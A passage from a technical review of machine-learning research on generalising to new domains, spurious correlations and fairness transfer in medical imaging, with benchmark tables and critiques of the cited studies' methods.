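The constraint makes the classifier give equal probability to every class at each domain's mean. The mean then has no effect on predictions, which is useful because the mean of a new domain is unknown. DARE uses the average covariance of the training domains in place of the new domain's covariance.

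The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over test domains. Every method trains only a last layer on the same ERM features. Reweighted ERM gives less weight to larger domains.

| Method | OfficeHome | VLCS | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 77.9 | 83.9 | 40.1 |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 78.1 | 84.0 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 42.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 40.2 |
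| DARE | 69.2 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 42.4 |

IRM scored seven points below ERM on DomainNet when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained whole networks, but two points above it in Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that IRM may learn worse features or be hard to optimise in a deep network. Their claim that earlier methods now consistently beat ERM is too generous, because IRM is behind ERM on VLCS and simple reweighting gives nearly the same gain as IRM on DomainNet.

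DARE improves on ERM by 1.6 points on average, a small part of the gain from cheating. The features contain the needed information, but most of the potential improvement seems to depend on knowing something about the test domain.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found further evidence for useful features. They trained 12,000 ERM networks to test a classic bound,

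$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + d + \lambda,$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are errors on the new and training domains, $d$ measures how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error of any single classifier on both. In the networks' features, $\lambda$ was small but $d$ was large. One last layer could have served both domains, even though the domains looked quite different.

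The distance between domains was also a poor predictor of error on the new domain, with a rank correlation of only about 0.15, compared with 0.71 for ordinary validation error. This is a problem for invariance methods, which try to reduce that distance.

### When the features are at fault

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, devised a way to locate the cause of a failure. They compare four error rates:

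- The model's error on the training domains.
- The error on the test domain of a last layer fitted to that domain alone.
- The error on the test domain of a last layer fitted to the training and test domains together.
- The model's actual error on the test domain.

If the error is high even with a last layer fitted only to the test domain, the features are inadequate. If it rises only when a single last layer is fitted to all the domains, the features are useful but arranged differently across domains. If it rises only with the model's own last layer, a suitable classifier existed but training did not find it.

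On a version of Colored MNIST, the learnt features separated the digits well in every domain, yet most methods had more than 80% error on new domains. The errors came from how the features were arranged, from the last layer, or from both. One invariance method, ERM+HSIC, lowered the error to 9% with the right penalty strength.

On Camelyon17, by contrast, inadequate features were the largest source of error for the models that did well. Even under ERM, training also tended to make the hospitals harder to tell apart, and the features then became less reliable for new hospitals.

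Galstyan and colleagues next tried frozen features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and Group DRO and IRM did no better, at 7.8% and 8.1%. The earlier ERM network had a different architecture and was trained from random weights, so this comparison shows the value of good starting features but not whether freezing them helps.

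Rare attributes may be another case where ERM's features fall short, given the slight gain there from balanced feature learning in SubpopBench.

### Vision-language models

Some evidence from newer models supports the idea that the last layer is the weak point. *From What to How*, a 2025 analysis of CLIP, compares two kinds of classifier built on CLIP's image features. One matches images to written class names, and the other is a linear classifier fitted to labelled images. Matching to text was more robust to spurious correlations, which suggests that fitting the linear classifier introduced some of the shortcuts. But matching to text was much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with images that contain misleading text.

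Backgrounds may be blamed for too many of CLIP's errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests 18 versions of the model and finds that changes in viewpoint and scale, and confusion between similar categories, explain errors that an earlier benchmark had attributed mainly to backgrounds. Refitting a last layer on data with balanced backgrounds would probably do little to reduce these errors.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that even the strongest of 15 models that answer questions about images frequently relied on spurious correlations. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with kinds of spurious correlation that were absent from those examples, but lowered overall performance. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use visual information they already had, but the experiment did not distinguish this from learning new features.

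## Why do gains on one dataset fail to appear on the next?

Gains often fail to carry over because a method corrects one imbalance in its training data, and the next dataset has a different imbalance or none. For example, the patients, the mix of diseases and the images can all differ at once at a new hospital. A method can also fail on familiar data if it balances groups unrelated to the cause of the model's errors.

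Gains also depend on the test data. In some benchmark datasets, the shortcut that a method removes is still useful for prediction at test time, so ERM should outperform that method.

### Fairness at a new hospital

Largely the same team that built SubpopBench later tested whether models that are fair at one hospital stay fair at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, to identify an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, or no disease.

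The study compared ERM with resampling, Group DRO, weight averaging and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. Each method was run with 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds for each combination of finding and attribute (age, race, sex, or race and sex together). The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment, either missing a disease or wrongly declaring a patient healthy.

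On new images from Boston, the rate of missed enlarged hearts under ERM differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap with a similar AUC. But among models that predicted whether a patient was healthy, the fairer ones had lower precision, and the reliability of their probabilities differed more between groups.

The researchers then tested the models on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam, which differ greatly from the Boston data. For example, a collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of the Spanish images and 28.4% of the images in one Maryland collection.

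Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the fairness gap in Boston predicted the gap elsewhere almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairest models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of condition and patient grouping, and below 0.5 in three more.

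Some arithmetic shows why this can happen. If the error rates of two groups change by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ after the move, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2.$$

Fairness training acts directly only on the gap in the original dataset. One ERM model trained in California misclassified ill patients as healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

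Yang and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing a model that would stay fair at new sites, using only data from Boston. They considered only models whose AUC in Boston was close to that of the best ERM model. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about a patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. When they picked each method's fairest model in Boston, DANN, which trains a network to hide the group, had the smallest average gap at the new sites.

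The statistical support for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for comparisons across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute. With 42 results per method, the test cannot give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵, even if every result for one method is better than every result for the other. Yang and colleagues seem to have applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of the results. If so, drawing more resamples would have made the p-values even smaller.

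A smaller gap between groups also does not necessarily mean better diagnosis. MEDFAIR, which measured worst-group AUC, ranked all three of its adversarial methods below ERM on new data. That ranking is compatible with a smaller gap if adversarial training makes error rates more equal without lowering them.

### Several changes at once

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of such failures. They trained a network on 12,024 skin cases from 17 US sites to choose among 27 categories of skin condition, and counted a prediction as correct if the right category was among the network's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on new cases from the US service but 12.86 points on cases from Colombia.

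Whether fairness transfers depends on what has changed. With $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the condition and $A$ for the demographic group, the rates behind equalised odds are

$$P(\hat Y \mid Y, A) = \sum_x P(\hat Y \mid X = x)\,P(X = x \mid Y, A).$$

For a fixed model, only the last factor can change. If a condition looks the same within each group at both sites, the equalised-odds gap stays the same, even if the condition becomes more common. Demographic parity can still change, because the model flags more people when more of them have the condition.

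Schrouff and colleagues tested each kind of change separately. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. After the researchers reweighted the data to match age and sex, three of the 27 categories still differed significantly in frequency. When they also matched patients by medical condition, the images still differed. None of the conditions that would guarantee a transfer of fairness held, so correcting only one of the three changes would not have restored the guarantee.

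Their other example comes from a single hospital system. The researchers trained a model on general intensive care patients to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on cardiac patients. The largest gap between age groups was about seven points in both settings, but the groups ranked differently. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in general intensive care but among the better served in cardiac care. A method that favoured this group in training might therefore have made the cardiac results less equal.

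### A change in age alone

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues showed in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (May 2026) that a single strong shift can also erase a gain. They resampled X-rays so that training and test patients differed more in age. At the strongest setting, a patient at one end of the age range was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one at the other end. The paper describes the training patients as younger and the test patients as older, although its sampling formula would do the reverse.

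For enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR, the table shows the average percentage change in the odds of a positive prediction for each extra ten years of age, among patients with the same true diagnosis. An increase of 32% per decade roughly triples the odds over 40 years.

| Method | No added shift | Moderate shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Resampling by age | 30.9 | 36.1 | 38.0 |
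| Adversarial training | 21.7 | 31.0 | 32.2 |
| Group DRO | 21.3 | 28.6 | 35.9 |
| JTT | 24.2 | 28.3 | 30.3 |
| New method | 17.7 | 21.3 | 23.5 |

ERM's disparity barely changes, while adversarial training's rises from 21.73% to 32.22%, almost exactly ERM's level. Group DRO starts with a much smaller disparity than ERM but ends with a larger one. Gains lasted better in the other experiment, which used CheXpert images to detect fluid around the lungs. Every other method still had a smaller disparity than ERM under the strongest shift, though adversarial training's advantage had shrunk to 0.6 points.

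Kurian and colleagues propose a rival method that penalises any straight-line trend between a patient's age and the size of the model's error. They explain how they chose the strength of their penalty but give no such details for the older methods. More careful tuning might have preserved some of the older methods' gains.

DANN succeeded in the hospital study, while adversarial training collapsed under one extreme shift in age, even though both experiments used the same type of network and many of the same X-rays. Both results could easily hold, because DANN's advantage was an average over many moves between real hospitals.

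### Balancing the wrong groups

Sometimes a method fails because it uses the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires to predict disease, and that these objects appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When researchers balanced the test data for the objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

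Alloula and colleagues built datasets with the same structure. In their X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is whether the patient has a pacemaker. This matches the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data it matches in only 50%, so it doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

A developer checking an ERM model on validation data similar to the training data would probably identify sex as the main problem. Accuracy there differed by 11.6 points between the sexes, but by only 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the unbiased test data, the sex gap was 5.2 points and the pacemaker gap was 22.0.

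The researchers made similar versions of MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments, each with a shortcut and a bystander attribute. Performance differs between the bystander groups, but the attribute, such as sex in the X-rays, does not cause the gap. They trained models with many different groupings. The table gives average test results for resampling and Group DRO over the four datasets, in per cent. All rows show accuracy across the bystander groups.

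| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Bystander | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Bystander and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Shortcut | 69.6 | 7.4 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, bystander and label | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Balancing the shortcut did much more to make the bystander groups equal than balancing those groups themselves. Balancing by the bystander attribute did about as badly as balancing random groups. On average, both were only about one point below ERM, less than the variation between runs. Some individual losses were much larger. For example, CFair, one of the adversarial methods in MEDFAIR, lowered AUC by 0.14 on MNIST.

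The proportions explain the pattern. The pacemaker matches the diagnosis in at least 80% of images for each sex, so giving one sex more weight cannot bring the overall share below 80%. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis brings that share to 50%, as in the test data. Balancing by pacemaker alone changes nothing, because half the patients already have one.

Alloula and colleagues turned this into a measure of how far the reweighted training data remain from the test data. There are eight combinations of shortcut, bystander and label, all equally common in the test data. If combination $c$ has share $q_c$ after reweighting, the distance is

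$$\sum_{c=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{q_c}.$$

The paper's formula reverses the two distributions, but its published values match this version. The distance is 0.527 for the original data and remains 0.527 when the groups leave out the link between shortcut and label. It falls to 0.113 with groups based on shortcut and label, and to zero with all eight combinations.

This distance predicted test performance well, with absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.97. But most groupings have one of only three distances, so the correlations mainly show that test performance depends on whether the groups capture the shortcut.

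The researchers suggest that bad groupings may explain some of the failures in MEDFAIR and similar benchmarks, but they did not test those datasets. They studied only spurious correlations, and other sources of bias, such as the wrong labels in the causal account by Jones and colleagues, may need different groups. Developers also rarely know the cause of the bias or have labels for it. Imperfect labels can still help. With noise added to half the group labels, worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, still above ERM's.

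### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Even with good groups, the best method on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores from SubpopBench. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++, and scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated across methods.

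Noise probably accounts for part of this, because worst-group accuracy is unreliable when a dataset has as many small groups as NICO++. Bell and colleagues point out that methods' scores differ about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, but random variation could also produce differences of that size.

They propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

- ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
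- Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. They train one model with ERM and another with group reweighting, then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

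$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ERM model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting helps the worst group a lot. If $K$ is close to zero or negative, the spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty. Unlike the mutual information that SubpopBench reports, $K$ also reflects how easily a network can learn the attribute and the label.

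The table's last column shows how strongly a benchmark's agreement with others depends on having a similar $K$, and higher is better. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's accuracy over groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy over methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
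| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG meets none of the three requirements. ERM does about equally well on every group, so there is no group with especially poor performance to improve. SubpopBench found that no method convincingly beats ERM on this dataset, but the lack of such a group makes that result weak evidence about the methods.

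The case against MultiNLI is less convincing. The dataset fails only the third requirement, and that result depends on comparing its $K$ with those of image datasets. But Bell and colleagues say that $K$ should not be compared between the image network and the language model they used. Group DRO has also clearly beaten ERM on MultiNLI in several studies, so the dataset can show a gain, even if we can infer little about images from it.

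A dataset can also pass the tests and still be unrealistic. Waterbirds has the highest agreement score in the table, but Tan and colleagues warn that it makes fairness problems look easier than they are.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best there. In a test on eight datasets, this rule gave the best or joint-best worst-group accuracy on five. But on average it was only 0.3 points better than always using Group DRO, and it was 0.8 points worse than always resampling the groups, though differences this small could easily be chance.

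### Datasets where the shortcut still helps

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most datasets used to test methods for unseen domains contain no shift that would make a spurious correlation harmful. On those datasets, a model that uses every correlation in the training data also does best on the test data.

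Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. Suppose a network computes one number from the animal and another from the background. In training, both numbers average 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent noise. They are equally informative, so ERM adds them.

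In a new region, the animals look the same, but the background's average for cows is $m$ and for camels $-m$. The ERM model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that looks only at the animal is always right $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of the time.

| Background in the new region | $m$ | ERM | Animal only |
|---|---|---|---|
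| As in training | 1 | 92% | 84% |
| Half as informative | 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 76% | 84% |
| Reversed | −1 | 50% | 84% |

ERM wins whenever $m$ is above about 0.41. If the background becomes half as informative, a method that removed it perfectly would still lose to ERM by two points. On a benchmark with this shift, the method would appear to fail even though it did what its designers intended.

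Salaudeen and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. Under these conditions, accuracy on new data no longer rises in step with accuracy on the original data. A benchmark meant to test for shortcuts may therefore fail to do so if it shows the reliable relationship that Miller and colleagues found, known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues found this relationship in most of the leading datasets they checked, which included several from DomainBed and WILDS.

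If they are right, ties with ERM on most of DomainBed are only weak evidence that invariance methods cannot remove shortcuts, and no evidence that they can. ERM might also win because it has learnt the stable features anyway. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) divides the causal structures studied in this field into those where ERM learns features that work in every domain and those where it does not.

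According to Stanford HAI, the researchers also advise against relying on averages over datasets. The same advice applies to averages over domains within a dataset. On Colored MNIST, for example, ERM's average in DomainBed hides its failure in the domain where the colours are reversed.

Pretraining makes such benchmarks even harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) finds signs that networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos already have information about the test domain. The effect is strongest when that domain resembles ImageNet and absent when the two are very different.

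### Do these datasets resemble real use?

However, a dataset may be a poor test of shortcut removal and still be a good test of a classifier. Miller and colleagues showed that the relationship Salaudeen and colleagues treat as a warning sign also appears in satellite images and wildlife camera photographs, which involve real changes of time and place that nobody designed to favour ERM. If most real shifts leave shortcuts somewhat useful, people who just want high accuracy on new data have good reason to use ERM.

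Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that overall accuracy can hide harmful shortcuts. Their search method, OODSelect, looks for parts of a test set where models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test images.

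A search for images with a negative relationship will tend to find some, even if the relationship is partly due to chance. The researchers report that the images in a subset share recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation. ERM could still be the best choice for the test set as a whole. The subsets matter most to someone whose own images resemble them, or who cares more about the worst results than the average.

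The datasets where specialised methods have done best also have unusual spurious signals. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) points out that in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, these signals are simple and change strongly between training and test data. The shifts in DomainBed's other datasets tend to be subtler and involve many features at once, which makes them harder to identify and remove.

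The same paper shows that gains also depend on the amount of training data. In its version of Colored MNIST, IRM scored 72.0% on the shifted test data with 500 training images, against 69.0% for ERM and 82.0% for a model trained on grey images. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%. A method's lead on a small dataset may therefore mostly disappear on a larger one.

The relevant test depends on how people will use the model. For example, many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain. If a hospital uses a classifier to sort old images, the drain remains a good clue, and a classifier trained with ERM should use it. But if the hospital wants to find untreated patients, who have no drains, a benchmark with drains in its images will overstate how well the classifier works.
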